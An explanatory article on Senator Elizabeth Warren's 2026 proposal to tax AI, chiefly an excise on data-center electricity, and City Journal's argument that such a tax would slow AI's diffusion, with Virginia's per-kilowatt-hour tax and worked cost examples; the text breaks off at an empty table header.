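# City Journal's objection to Elizabeth Warren's AI tax

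## What is the dispute, and what did Warren propose?

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and City Journal, a free-market magazine, disagree about whether the United States should tax artificial intelligence. In a May 27, 2026, *Time* op-ed titled "Why We Need to Tax AI", Warren called for higher taxes on corporations and large fortunes, and for a new tax on the energy that data centers use. The full text appears in the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren for TIME* (2026). City Journal replied on May 29 with *Elizabeth Warren's AI Tax Mistake* (2026). According to its subheading, policy should encourage AI's diffusion and should not tax the infrastructure that makes the technology useful.

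A data center is a large building full of servers and networking equipment that store, process and analyze information, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are important for AI* (2025). Developers train AI models in data centers, and a question typed into a chatbot usually goes to one to be answered. Data centers also handle bank transactions, video streams and office email.

An excise tax is a tax on a particular good or activity, often a fixed amount per unit, like the federal tax on each gallon of gasoline. Warren's version, called the "energy excise" here, would tax the energy a data center uses, most naturally by the kilowatt-hour, the unit in which utilities sell electricity. A wealth tax applies every year to what a person owns, such as shares, houses, art and cash, whereas an income tax applies to what the person earns. Economists use "diffusion" to mean the spread of a technology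 from its makers into everyday use by firms, governments and households, as when a hospital starts using AI to read scans. Training a better model does not count as diffusion, at least until someone puts the model to use.

### The senator and the magazine

Warren was a law professor and bankruptcy specialist before she held elected office. From 2008 to 2010 she chaired the congressional panel that oversaw the bank bailout, and then advised President Obama on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *WARREN, Elizabeth*. She won her Senate seat in 2012 and ran unsuccessfully for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020. Her current term ends in January 2031.

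Warren's seat on the Senate Finance Committee, which she joined in 2021, gives the proposal more weight than an ordinary opinion piece would have. The committee handles taxation and revenue policy, including oversight of the Internal Revenue Service, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren to Join Senate Finance Committee; Will Introduce Wealth Tax* (2021). A federal tax on data centers would therefore ordinarily go through the committee. Her office's page on committee work lists a wealth tax first among the reforms she pursues there. But she is in the minority, and even Common Dreams, a progressive news site that covered the op-ed sympathetically, called action of this kind a long shot while Republicans controlled the federal government.

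City Journal is a quarterly magazine that also publishes daily online. It dates its first issue to 1990 and names economic freedom, welfare reform, proactive policing and school choice among its causes. Its publisher is the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that says on its own page that more economic freedom is essential to widespread prosperity. Antony Fisher and William J. Casey founded the institute in New York in 1978, and The Washington Times' *Manhattan Institute* describes it as conservative and market-oriented.

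On May 21, six days before Warren's op-ed, City Journal published *AI Policy Should Focus on Diffusion, Not Redistribution* (2026). The magazine warned in the subtitle that a new "progressive vision" could slow the gains it is meant to share. Its reply to Warren applied the same position to her proposal.

### Why Warren wants to tax AI

The op-ed is fewer than a thousand words long. Most of it gives reasons for a tax, and one paragraph describes the tax's design.

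Warren begins by arguing that the economy already funnels money to the very rich and that AI could make the divide much worse. She quotes unnamed tech executives who have warned of a "permanent underclass". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has also raised concerns about inequality. He wrote in January that the "extreme levels of inequality" he foresees justify a more robust tax policy on moral grounds, as Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports. Amodei also argued that billionaires have a practical reason to back a well-made tax, because they will end up with a bad one if they don't.

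Her next reason is jobs. Companies are laying off workers "in the name of AI", a phrase that leaves open how many of those layoffs AI caused. Tech executives predict that AI will soon automate most white-collar tasks, though Warren grants that some of this may be hyperbole. (In late May, by Roll Call's account, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared now looked less likely.) She adds that many Americans get health insurance through an employer, so a family can lose its coverage as well as its income in a layoff. Even households that keep their jobs could suffer, she writes, if the enthusiasm for AI turns out to be a financial bubble that bursts.

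Warren also writes that AI data centers are driving up what families pay for electricity, by as much as 267 percent over five years for those who live near large ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Elizabeth Warren* (2026) quotes her earlier post of May 12, in which she wrote that a single AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households and that utilities pass the cost of upgrades on to customers. In the op-ed, she connects the bills to protests at town meetings and to local campaigns for moratoriums on construction. Seven in ten Americans told Gallup in May that they opposed data centers near them, according to NOTUS's *Democrats' Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges*.

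The fourth reason is that companies pay payroll taxes on their workers but get tax breaks when they invest in technology, which Warren calls "a tax penalty for hiring human beings". An employer who pays someone $100,000 a year owes another $7,650 in payroll taxes for Social Security and Medicare, but owes no comparable tax on a server.

The tax break, called bonus depreciation, lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment from its taxable profit in the year the equipment goes into service. Ordinary rules spread the deduction over several years. President Trump's 2025 tax law made full bonus depreciation permanent (Almazora, 2026, *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft*). If a company spends $1 million on servers and pays the 21 percent federal corporate rate, bonus depreciation saves it $210,000 in tax at once. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years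 would save it $42,000 a year. The total is the same, but with bonus depreciation the company has the money earlier and can invest it. Companies could always deduct salaries in the year they paid them, so the 2025 law gives equipment the same treatment under the income tax, but companies still owe payroll tax only when they hire people.

Warren returned to this point in September, when she and Senators Tina Smith and Jeff Merkley wrote to the heads of Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, to ask how much the companies had deducted for AI and data centers under the 2025 law. Meta's federal income tax fell from $9.6 billion in 2024 to $2.8 billion in 2025, although its profit was about the same in both years. Its capital spending reached $72 billion in 2025, and according to Almazora's account of the letters, the senators noted that much of that spending may have been deductible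 immediately.

A shift from workers to machines could also reduce the government's revenue. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalog of options from a policy center at Vanderbilt University. Current law taxes capital more lightly than labor, so if AI moves income from wages to the owners of capital, revenue for public services could shrink even as the economy grows. Warren does not spell this out, but her spending plans depend on avoiding that loss or making it up with new taxes.

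She closes by arguing that the American people deserve a share of AI's success because they have already contributed to it. She says that AI learned from human creativity, that federal research money helped pay for it, and that its data centers stand on American land and draw on a shared electric grid. On the day the op-ed came out, Warren (2026) posted this argument on Bluesky as the short case for the tax and left out the layoffs and the power bills. Unlike her other arguments, this one would still apply if the forecast of mass unemployment turned out wrong and regulators found another way to hold down power bills.

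### The taxes she proposes

Warren names three kinds of tax and leaves open the possibility of a fourth. She would raise taxes on corporations and on capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares, and she would close what she calls corporate loopholes. As part of this, she would strengthen the corporate minimum tax, which she helped pass in 2022. It requires companies with average yearly profits above $1 billion to pay at least 15 percent of the profit they report to shareholders, however many deductions they can claim.

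The wealth tax addresses a gap in the income tax. A founder whose shares rise by a billion dollars owes no income tax on the gain until selling them, and may never need to sell. Warren writes that "AI billionaires" get rich this way, through stock valuations, and so avoid the tax they would owe on the same amount in salary. In March, two months before the op-ed, she had reintroduced a bill for a 2 percent yearly tax on fortunes above $50 million.

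The energy excise is the only one of the three that applies specifically to AI. Ramzanali sorts the options similarly. He lists a tax on data-center electricity among ten taxes on data centers, and puts corporate, capital gains and wealth taxes under general reforms relevant to AI. Warren introduces the excise as "going to the source" by taxing AI companies directly. She writes that trillion-dollar companies own or operate most AI data centers. She wants a "reasonable" tax that focuses on the companies able to afford it and grows with AI's impact, so that "the bigger the data center, the more they pay."

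An excise on each kilowatt-hour is due whether or not the data center makes money, unlike a tax on profits. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, Ramzanali wrote in October 2026, so a higher corporate rate would collect nothing from them for now. Warren does not make this argument, but Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, made it the same week for his own tax on tokens, the units of data that AI models process. Casar wrote, in a passage that Common Dreams quotes, that a tax like his would work even if employers fired workers before AI companies showed a profit.

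Finally, Warren says that Congress should not be afraid of "even bigger and bolder proposals", including some that sound radical today, though she names none. Broadband Breakfast counted the energy excise among these proposals, but Warren introduces it earlier in the op-ed, as the place to start.

She also lists problems that she would handle by means other than a tax. She calls for regulation against AI's worst harms, such as cyberattacks, and closer scrutiny of the private lenders who finance many AI deals. Her list also includes AI's demand for energy and the need to protect families from soaring utility bills. Warren wrote that the excise would let families recoup "some of the gains of AI". She does not present it as a refund on electricity bills, or as a way to make data centers use less power. Independent Women's *Why We Don't Need to Tax AI* (2026), a critical piece from a conservative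 women's group, misreads the tax as a way for families to recoup their higher energy costs.

### Where the money would go

Warren ties most of her proposed spending to AI's effects on work. If millions of people lose their jobs, the government will need funds for universal health care, so that a visit to the doctor does not bankrupt them. If AI changes the nature of work, the government will need to pay for free education, apprenticeships and a guaranteed job for anyone who wants one. Stronger unemployment insurance would support families in the meantime.

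By the end of the op-ed, Warren drops the conditions. She presents taxing AI as the promise of a country that treats health care as a human right, guarantees every American a good job and opens education to people who are not wealthy. This would permanently enlarge the welfare state, which requires a very different budget from insurance against a shock that may or may not come. She would presumably want these programs even if AI destroyed few jobs. She also does not match any tax to any program, so a reader cannot tell how much the energy excise is supposed to fund and how much would come from the wealth tax and the corporate taxes, which could be far larger.

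### What the op-ed leaves open

Warren gives no rate for the energy excise, and its effects depend almost entirely on the rate. An American household uses somewhat more than 10,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, so a data center that draws as much as 100,000 households, the comparison Warren uses, consumes a little over a billion. Each cent of tax per kilowatt-hour would cost that data center more than $10 million a year. A "reasonable" rate could be a tenth of a cent or several cents per kilowatt-hour.

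Warren also gives no size threshold, though her wish to focus on companies that can afford the tax suggests an exemption for small operators. The phrase about bigger data centers paying more could mean either a flat or a graduated charge per kilowatt-hour. A data center that uses ten times as much electricity would pay ten times the tax under a flat charge, and more than that under a graduated one, which would work like income tax brackets. Broadband Breakfast guessed at a tax "on a per-kilowatt basis", which taken literally would tax the rate at which a data center draws power rather than the total electricity it uses.

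The text also uses both "AI data centers" and "data centers," leaving it unclear whether a building that mostly serves video or payroll software would owe the tax. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, addressed such questions in more detail in an August white paper (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). He proposed his own excise tax, which would exclude internet infrastructure, small in-house computing departments and small local operators.

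Warren does not estimate the tax's revenue or say how the money would reach the families who are meant to recoup AI's gains. It could come as a yearly check, a credit on the electricity bill, or public services that benefit them only indirectly. Independent Women, which opposes the plan, complained about this gap a week after the op-ed. In August NOTUS also called the plan "light on specifics", but judged that it would probably raise substantial funds without shutting data centers down.

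Warren asserts without argument that the excise would let families share in the gains while "America continues to stay competitive in the AI race". Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, disagrees. "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere," he told Roll Call, with China in mind. Warren and Rounds are both talking about which country builds the leading AI. City Journal's objection concerns a related question, how quickly AI comes into use across the economy once it is built. A country could keep its lead in building models and still be slow to adopt them, so even if Warren is right about the race, she has not yet answered the magazine's objection.

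## What does City Journal argue in reply?

City Journal argues that the country should get AI into wide use before worrying about how to divide the gains. Its May 29 reply calls Warren's tax a mistake in the headline and, in the line underneath, objects to taxing "the infrastructure needed to make [AI] useful". Every answer from a model takes computing and therefore electricity, so a tax on data-center power is partly a tax on using AI, even though the data center's operator sends in the payment.

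That objection applies to only part of Warren's plan. She names three kinds of tax, and only the energy excise falls on infrastructure as such. The other two are a yearly tax on a founder's shares and a higher rate on capital gains.

The magazine explains its reasons at more length in two other essays. One came out eight days before the reply and criticized a different group of Democrats. The other followed in the summer and named the magazine's program. Neither discusses a tax on electricity, so readers have to infer a verdict on the energy excise from the essays' general case for diffusion.

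### The case against starting with redistribution

In mid-May a group of Democratic strategists, former Obama and Biden officials and center-left technologists launched the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which aims to spread the gains from AI broadly. Its board includes the journalist Dylan Matthews, the data analyst David Shor and Morris Katz, an adviser to Zohran Mamdani, according to City Journal. The founders fear that AI could concentrate wealth, weaken workers' bargaining power and displace large numbers of people. The magazine describes their early proposals as a larger safety net, higher taxes on capital and stronger labor protections. Warren's op-ed, published a week later, also proposed the first two.

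In a May 21 essay, City Journal complains that these are familiar left-wing ideas repackaged. That may be true, but it isn't a reason to think they're wrong. The magazine's own recommendations (easier permits, lighter regulation, and low taxes on investment) also long predate AI.

City Journal's more serious complaint is that the center has misdiagnosed the problem. It says the "first-order task" is to get AI into enough firms, workplaces and public institutions to produce large gains to share. It thinks the main constraints are likely to be on the supply side, in energy, data centers and the money to deploy AI at scale. Investors deciding whether to finance a data center compare its after-tax return with what their money would earn elsewhere. If a tax lowers that return, they drop the least promising projects. This leaves less computing power available, so fewer businesses adopt AI, and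 the economy loses the growth and jobs that adoption would have brought.

City Journal argues that the stakes are high, citing Goldman Sachs analysts who think generative AI could add about 7 percent to the world's GDP in ten years, or about 0.7 percent a year, if businesses adopt it widely. The magazine allows that the figure may be optimistic but argues, rightly, that even smaller improvements in productivity would matter a lot for living standards. But because the estimate assumes widespread adoption, it can't be used to judge whether a tax of a given size would stop AI from spreading. It only suggests how much the world would lose if that happened.

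The essay also compares AI to the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports that the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson showed did lasting harm to some American workers and towns. City Journal takes this to show that economic change can be disruptive and that governments need better ways to help people adapt. It says many people instead wrongly concluded that trade itself was bad, and it expects the same mistake with AI.

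The comparison with Chinese trade can just as easily support Warren. The United States took the gains first and left compensation for later, and the compensation turned out to be small. In a 2013 paper, Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that government payments to the hardest-hit areas rose by far less than earnings there fell. City Journal wants people to get better help this time, but it doesn't name a program to provide that help or a way to fund it.

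City Journal argues that distribution becomes a question "only then", after policy has done what it can to maximize the gains. It does not explain how to tell when that point has been reached. The energy excise partly avoids this problem because its revenue depends on how much electricity data centers use, so it would collect little while AI was a small business and more as it grew. Congress could also start with a very low rate and write later increases into the law.

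### "Diffusionism"

The summer essay turns this preference into a political program that City Journal calls "diffusionism", which aims to put AI's capabilities into as many hands as possible. The magazine presents this as a means of distribution as well as growth. According to the essay, building a working software application once took a team of engineers and tens of thousands of dollars, but one person with no formal training can now do it in days, and similar changes are happening in design, legal analysis, accounting and tutoring. The essay cites experiments in which AI tools helped the least skilled workers most. It also borrows venture capitalist Michael Bloch's imagined example of a professional who loses her job to AI, then uses AI to build a niche product and ends up earning more than before.

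When City Journal speaks of spreading the gains, it mostly means spreading the ability to do things, whereas Warren mostly means spreading money and public services. A bookkeeper who can handle twice as many clients with AI has gained in City Journal's sense, and will also gain in Warren's sense if her fees don't fall. But if every other bookkeeper has the same tool and fees fall by half, her clients get most of the benefit.

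The essay's central claim is that "a society cannot redistribute prosperity it has failed to generate". This is hard to dispute, and Warren would have no reason to, since an excise on data centers raises nothing if nobody builds any. The disagreement is about how large the tax should be. A tax of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour and a tax of ten cents would both take money from the builders of data centers, but only the ten-cent tax could plausibly leave the country without AI's benefits.

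Much of the essay is about public opinion, because City Journal expects a hostile public to produce hostile policy, including "punitive taxes", moratoriums, licensing schemes and refused permits. The essay looks for a potential pro-AI majority in a survey by the polling firm Echelon Insights, which sorts Americans into seven groups. Two enthusiastic groups make up 30 percent of voters. Adding a center-left group that likes technology but is slightly cool on AI would bring the total to 42 percent. The rest would have to come from "Passive Youth", a younger group that is skeptical but not deeply opposed and makes up 18 percent of the electorate.

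This count overstates the base because it assumes that everyone in both enthusiastic groups views AI favorably. The larger group has a net favorability toward AI of +56, so at most 78 percent of its members view AI favorably. Correcting both groups this way reduces the base from 30 percent of voters to about 25 percent.

Recent votes on data centers have gone badly for the magazine's side. Voters considered 47 ballot measures on them in 2026, most of which would restrict construction, and favored the "allow" side in only one, in the small town of Harwood, North Dakota. The count comes from Weidinger (2026), *Will New Taxes on Data Centers Pay for Expanded Benefits?*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank.

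City Journal advises making the case to communities "in terms of tangible local benefit". Tax revenue is about as tangible a benefit as a data center can offer, since it employs few people once built. A county that taxes the equipment inside, as Loudoun County in Virginia does, can point to the schools and roads the money pays for. Revenue from Warren's excise would go to Washington, so people living near a data center would benefit only if Congress sent some of it back. That is an objection to the design of her tax, and it suggests that some other taxes on data centers could help the magazine's cause.

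### What the magazine wants instead

Instead of redistribution, the May 21 essay proposes that governments make it easier to build data centers and energy projects, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers to AI adoption, and preserve the incentives to invest and start businesses. It gives no examples of these barriers. One might be a rule that makes a licensed professional redo work that an AI tool has already done well. The summer essay gives a little more detail on construction, naming transmission lines, land-use rules, permits, and the water and grid demands that increasingly determine whether a project goes ahead.

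City Journal also wants government to use AI. Agencies could issue permits faster, reduce backlogs, detect fraud and deliver services more effectively, and the magazine suggests that this may be the most underappreciated part of the debate. Its case for broad benefits is also easiest to accept here. If a state agency processes disability claims in a week instead of six months, claimants benefit even if they don't own shares, run a business or know how to use a chatbot. But the agency has to buy the software and train its staff, so spreading AI's benefits this way requires public money.

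These measures could be combined with a tax. If faster permits and new power lines cut a data center's electricity cost by one cent per kilowatt-hour and an excise added half a cent, power would still be cheaper than before. City Journal could answer that it would be cheaper still without the excise, but that is true of nearly any tax. The magazine needs to explain why this one does more harm than the alternatives.

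City Journal's writers tend to treat AI taxes and bans as parts of one movement. In an April essay for the magazine, Sanjana Friedman described an "extractivist" view of AI, in which the industry takes far more than it gives and the public must make up the difference with taxes or outright bans. She listed punitive taxation of AI firms alongside moratoriums, local vetoes and aggressive federal limits on model development, and warned that these could slow or even stop AI if adopted wholesale. Her best argument is that holding back AI can do harm that nobody sees. If a country chose not to develop a system that detects cancer earlier, some patients who might have lived would die without anyone seeing that the policy was responsible. A tax could do the same kind of harm by making the system slightly too expensive for a clinic to buy.

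Warren fits this description only in part. Her closing claim that the public supplied the land, research money and human creativity resembles the extractivist view. But she also writes that AI "holds tremendous promise" and asks for a "reasonable" tax. Unlike a moratorium, which raises no money, a tax meant to raise money depends on data centers continuing to run.

*Don’t Snuff Out the AI Data-Center Boom*, by James Meigs, a senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute, quotes figures from the energy analyst Robert Bryce showing that more than 70 communities took steps to limit or block new data centers between January and April 2026. After New York paused construction of large data centers for a year, Allison Schrager, an economist at the institute, wrote that such restrictions are a "friction" that reduces growth. In the column, which the institute excerpted in its July newsletter, she added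 that a state has little control, because "if one state doesn't build data centers, another will." A federal excise would differ from a state restriction because a company could not avoid it by moving from New York to Ohio, and could still build if it paid the tax.

By late August, pro-growth governors from Texas to Pennsylvania had begun to respond to public anger about data centers, and City Journal was drawing its own distinctions among the crackdowns. The subheading of its *The Rise of the “Tough on Data Centers” Politician* (2026) reads in part, "not all crackdowns are created equal."

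### Where the idea comes from

City Journal warns that America could squander its advantage in AI "by failing to spread what it builds". This is a version of the argument that a country gains more from using a technology than from inventing it. The best-known recent advocate of that view is Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, who set it out in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Neither of the two City Journal essays names Ding.

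Ding thinks that the technologies that matter most to a country's power are "general-purpose" ones, such as electricity and the computer, which can improve work in almost every industry. They raise productivity slowly, over decades, because each industry has to learn how to use them. The country that benefits most is the one where they spread furthest, which may not be the one with the best laboratories. Ding was arguing against a common account in which a country pulls ahead by dominating a new industry, such as cotton textiles or chemicals, and collecting the profits while others catch up. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy, and Ding credits the spread of machine-based manufacturing across American industry. In the 1980s Japan seemed likely to overtake the United States because of its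 strength in semiconductors and consumer electronics. It did not, Ding argues, because computers came into wider use in the American economy.

Economists had already worked out much of the mechanism. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg coined the term "general-purpose technologies" in the 1990s, and in 1990 the economic historian Paul David described how long electricity took to change American factories. In 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Their share took about another twenty years to reach half. A steam-powered factory drove all its machines from one central shaft, and replacing the steam engine with one big electric motor didn't help much. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

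David's history is useful to both sides. Factory electrification sped up after about 1914, when the real price of power from utilities fell substantially, which supports City Journal's view that cheap inputs help a technology spread. But cheaper electricity was not enough on its own, because factories also had to be redesigned, and that took engineers, managers and new buildings.

Ding argues that the decisive institutions are those that train large numbers of ordinary engineers and connect them with industry, which he calls "skill infrastructure". The United States had an edge over Germany in the practical training of mechanical engineers, and later over Japan in computer science education. City Journal accepts his goal but sees the bottleneck as power plants, data centers and capital. The difference matters for tax policy because training costs public money, and Warren wants to spend part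 of her revenue on free education and apprenticeships. If Ding is right about what holds diffusion back, a modest tax on computing that paid for the right kind of training could speed up the spread of AI. That would depend on how Congress spent the money, since Warren's other priorities, such as universal health care, would do much less for adoption.

### The argument in steps

Put together from the magazine's several pieces and applied to the energy excise, the argument runs as follows:

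1. AI's benefits come from its use. (Empirical)
2. Wide use needs cheap and plentiful computing. (Empirical)
3. A tax on the electricity that data centers use makes computing dearer or scarcer. (Empirical)
4. The tax therefore shrinks the gains that it is meant to share. (Conclusion)

The safest of these claims is that benefits come from use, though it has exceptions. Shareholders and construction workers gain from the building boom before anyone uses what is built. Data centers also train new models, and an excise would tax electricity used for training at the same rate as electricity used to answer a hospital's questions. Part of the tax would fall on development, which affects use only later and less directly.

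City Journal's argument depends most on its claim about cheap and plentiful computing, which is also the claim it supports least. The May 21 essay says that energy, data centers and capital are "likely" to be the key constraints but offers no data. Everyone agrees that AI needs computing, but the argument also requires that a somewhat higher price would lead a significant number of firms to use AI less or not at all. A firm that hesitates because its records are a mess, or because no one on staff knows how to check the output, would hesitate at the lower price too.

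Critics of similar taxes have explained how the cost could reach such a firm. The tax analyst Adam Michel writes in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that taxes on AI's inputs "pyramid through downstream products". The data center charges the software company more, and the software company charges the hospital more. If both companies add a 20 percent margin to their costs, a dollar of tax becomes $1.44 for the hospital. Michel objects that this produces a hidden tax whose size depends on how many companies stand between the data center and the customer. The problem is worst when a tax applies again at every stage. Warren's excise would apply once, to the data center's electricity, so only the margins could enlarge it.

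The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, made a similar case in June against a tax on computing power. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), ITIF warns that the tax would slow the spread of AI in industries that rely on it for prediction and trend analysis. It also predicts that the tax would push investment abroad. The two warnings often appear together, but they are separate. If data centers moved to Canada to escape the tax, the United States would lose the investment, but an American insurer could still use a model running there, so its use of AI might change little.

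City Journal's claim that a tax makes computing scarcer is also in some tension with its own account of the bottleneck. If permits and grid connections limit how many data centers get built, companies want to build more than they can, and those that succeed can charge high prices for scarce computing. A moderate tax would take some of that extra profit without changing how many data centers get built. It would reduce supply mainly where companies were free to build and the expected returns were barely high enough to justify building. City Journal's permitting reforms would make that situation more common, so its objection to the tax would be stronger if they were adopted.

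Even if all three premises hold, it follows only that the total gain would be smaller. To show that the tax is a mistake, the magazine would also have to show that the loss outweighs whatever the revenue pays for. In an invented example, AI adds $100 billion a year to national income, and $20 billion of it reaches ordinary households. An excise raises $5 billion for those households and shrinks the total gain to $98 billion. If they still get a fifth of the total gain, plus the $5 billion, they have $24.6 billion and are better off. The total gain would have to fall below $75 billion before the tax left them poorer.

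City Journal can reply that such losses compound. A tax that lowered the economy's growth by a tenth of a percentage point every year would leave national income about 3 percent smaller after thirty years than it would otherwise have been. That would be a very large effect for a tax on one industry's electricity, but the example shows why the magazine cares so much about growth, and why the size of the effect matters more than its direction.

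### What the argument leaves alone

The magazine's reasoning also applies to Warren's corporate taxes, though less directly than to the energy excise. The May 21 essay opposes taxes that reduce the returns to investment, and raising corporate rates or ending immediate deductions for servers would do that. Michel goes further, arguing that taxes on capital hurt workers because companies invest less, and productivity and wages then grow more slowly.

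City Journal responds to Warren's fear of mass layoffs by predicting that AI will let more people do higher-value work and start businesses. It offers no plan for what to do if she is right. Neither essay addresses her point that laid-off workers often lose their health insurance, or her warning about a financial bubble.

The argument mostly does not apply to the wealth tax, because a yearly charge on large fortunes does not raise the price of computing. The tax could still affect diffusion if it led founders and investors to put less money into new companies, but that claim about saving and investment would need its own evidence. City Journal does oppose wealth taxes, mostly on the grounds that they drive rich residents away. In March its newsletter covered a proposed California ballot measure for a 5 percent tax on residents worth more than $1 billion, and City Journal (2026) noted that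 the investor Peter Thiel and Google's co-founder Larry Page would be leaving the state to avoid it. Friedman wrote that the same initiative threatened to fracture California's AI startups. Moving to Texas or Florida would avoid a state tax but not a federal one.

Wider use also doesn't change who owns the AI companies. The summer essay treats concentration as a problem of access, in which a powerful technology stays inside a few large firms. Suppose diffusionism succeeds completely, and every dentist, plumber and town clerk in the country uses AI every day. Most of them would pay subscriptions to a handful of companies, whose shares would be worth more than they are now. The dentist might be much better off and the owners richer still, but Warren's complaint that billionaires pay lower tax rates than the workers they fire would be as strong as before.

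City Journal also has no direct reply to Warren's claim that the public is owed a share because it helped to build AI. That claim is about fairness, so a forecast about growth cannot settle it. The magazine could say that the public gets its share through the better services and cheaper expertise that AI provides. Warren could accept that and still ask why the companies should get the land, the grid and the publicly funded research on such good terms.

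## How would a tax on data-center electricity work, and who would pay it?

Warren left the design of her tax open, but Virginia has already settled most of the details for its own. Since July 1, 2026, the state has charged data centers 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour they use. The measure lasts two years, and TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind in the nation. In August, Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a federal version at a flat one cent.

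### What gets taxed, and who sends the payment

Utilities already meter data centers, so collecting the tax would require little new administration. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), the utility adds the tax as a separate line on the bill, and whoever is responsible for the account owes it. Many data centers have a landlord who owns the building and tenants who own the servers. If the landlord holds the account, the landlord owes the tax and usually recovers it from the tenants under the lease. Salinas's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026) places the tax on "each data center" without naming a payer, so the Treasury would have to pick one.

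Both texts tax all the electricity a site uses, including power for cooling and lights, but exempt small sites. Salinas would exempt any facility of one megawatt or less, about what 800 American homes draw on average, and Virginia uses a similar threshold. Virginia also excludes facilities that mainly provide internet access or communication services.

Warren wants bigger data centers to pay more. If that means a graduated rate, operators would be tempted to split their sites. Suppose a site owed one cent per kilowatt-hour on its first 100 megawatts of demand and two cents on the rest. A 1,000-megawatt site running at full power all year would owe about $166 million, compared with $88 million at a flat one-cent rate. Its owner could save almost $79 million a year by registering it as ten data centers of 100 megawatts each. Congress could prevent this by adding together all the sites under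 common ownership, as the tax code does elsewhere for affiliated companies. Under a flat tax, owners would have little reason to split a site that size, because they would have to divide it into a thousand pieces to get below the tax's threshold.

Virginia's effective tax rate falls once the industry uses more than about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, because the state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest to operators in proportion to what each one paid. If the industry used twice that much electricity, the refunds would cut the effective rate in half. Warren wants a tax that grows with AI's impact, so she would have to leave out a cap like this.

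Lawmakers can also charge for capacity. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) describes an alternative that the state did not adopt, a fee of $35 to $45 per kilowatt of output from data centers' diesel generators. Operators would owe the fee whether their servers were busy or idle, so it would not raise the cost of answering one more question with AI. City Journal's objection therefore applies more directly to an excise on kilowatt-hours, which does raise that cost.

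### Where the tax leaks

Some developers build gas turbines next to their data centers because a grid connection can take years. A tax that applied only to utility bills would give them another reason to do it. Virginia taxes the power that a data center generates for itself. The Uptime Institute, an advisory group for the data-center industry, points out that this stops operators from avoiding the tax by generating their own power. The Salinas bill would also tax both grid and on-site power, according to her announcement on Capitol Releases. No utility sends a bill for on-site power, so the state has to rely more on the operator to report how much it generates. Virginia makes operators report this to the environmental agency every quarter, and regulators check the figures.

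An exemption for small operators creates another loophole, because a large AI company could rent space from many of them. To prevent this, the excise in the Senate Finance Committee's August white paper would exempt small local operators only if they do not sell their services to a "hyperscaler", a giant cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft.

A more basic problem is that electricity use doesn't show whether a data center is running AI. A data center that streams films pays the same rate as one that trains a chatbot, while AI that runs on a phone or on a small company's own server isn't taxed. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that any legal definition of taxable computing will be so narrow that companies relabel their work, or so broad that it covers everything with a processor. Taxing electricity avoids most of the relabeling, since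 a kilowatt-hour is easy to define, but the tax follows AI only loosely. If a new chip does twice as much work with the same power, the tax on each answer falls by half, and revenue could stay flat while AI's effect on the economy doubles.

Finally, Albrecht warns that a tax only in the United States would push the training of models to Canada, the Gulf states or anywhere else with cheap power and lower taxes. But moving a data center is also expensive, and the largest cost may come from delay. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, the same data center would pay $8.76 million a year in tax, so a year of delay would cost as much as 57 years of tax. A developer would be foolish to wait even a few months for a foreign site to avoid that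 tax. At ten cents, less than six years of tax would equal the cost of the delay, and the threat to leave becomes believable.

Virginia's first collection fell well short of expectations, even though electricity use is easy to meter. State officials told a Senate committee that the tax should have produced about $100 million for July and August, but it brought in about $26 million, as Scott (2026) reported in *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*. Officials were still "optimistic" about reaching $600 million for the year, according to Kutner (2026) in *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million*. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, $26 million implies an average draw of about 1.6 gigawatts. The Electric Power Research Institute put Virginia's data centers at more than twice that level in 2023. The industry is very unlikely to have shrunk by half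 in one summer, so the missing money probably reflects late payments, slow billing or disagreement about which sites are taxable.

### A worked example

Warren gave no rate, so these figures are illustrative. A one-gigawatt data center running at full load uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year (one million kilowatts times 8,760 hours). Each cent of tax per kilowatt-hour would therefore cost it $87.6 million a year, the same figure Techstrong IT gives for the Salinas bill.

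Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year, including buildings, chips and power. A tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would add about 1 percent to that. A ten-cent tax would cost $876 million a year and add a little over 10 percent. Cooling raises the power draw above one gigawatt and idle servers lower it, but neither changes these estimates much.

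| Tax per kilowatt-hour | Yearly tax on a one-gigawatt site | Share of the site's yearly cost | National revenue if use stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
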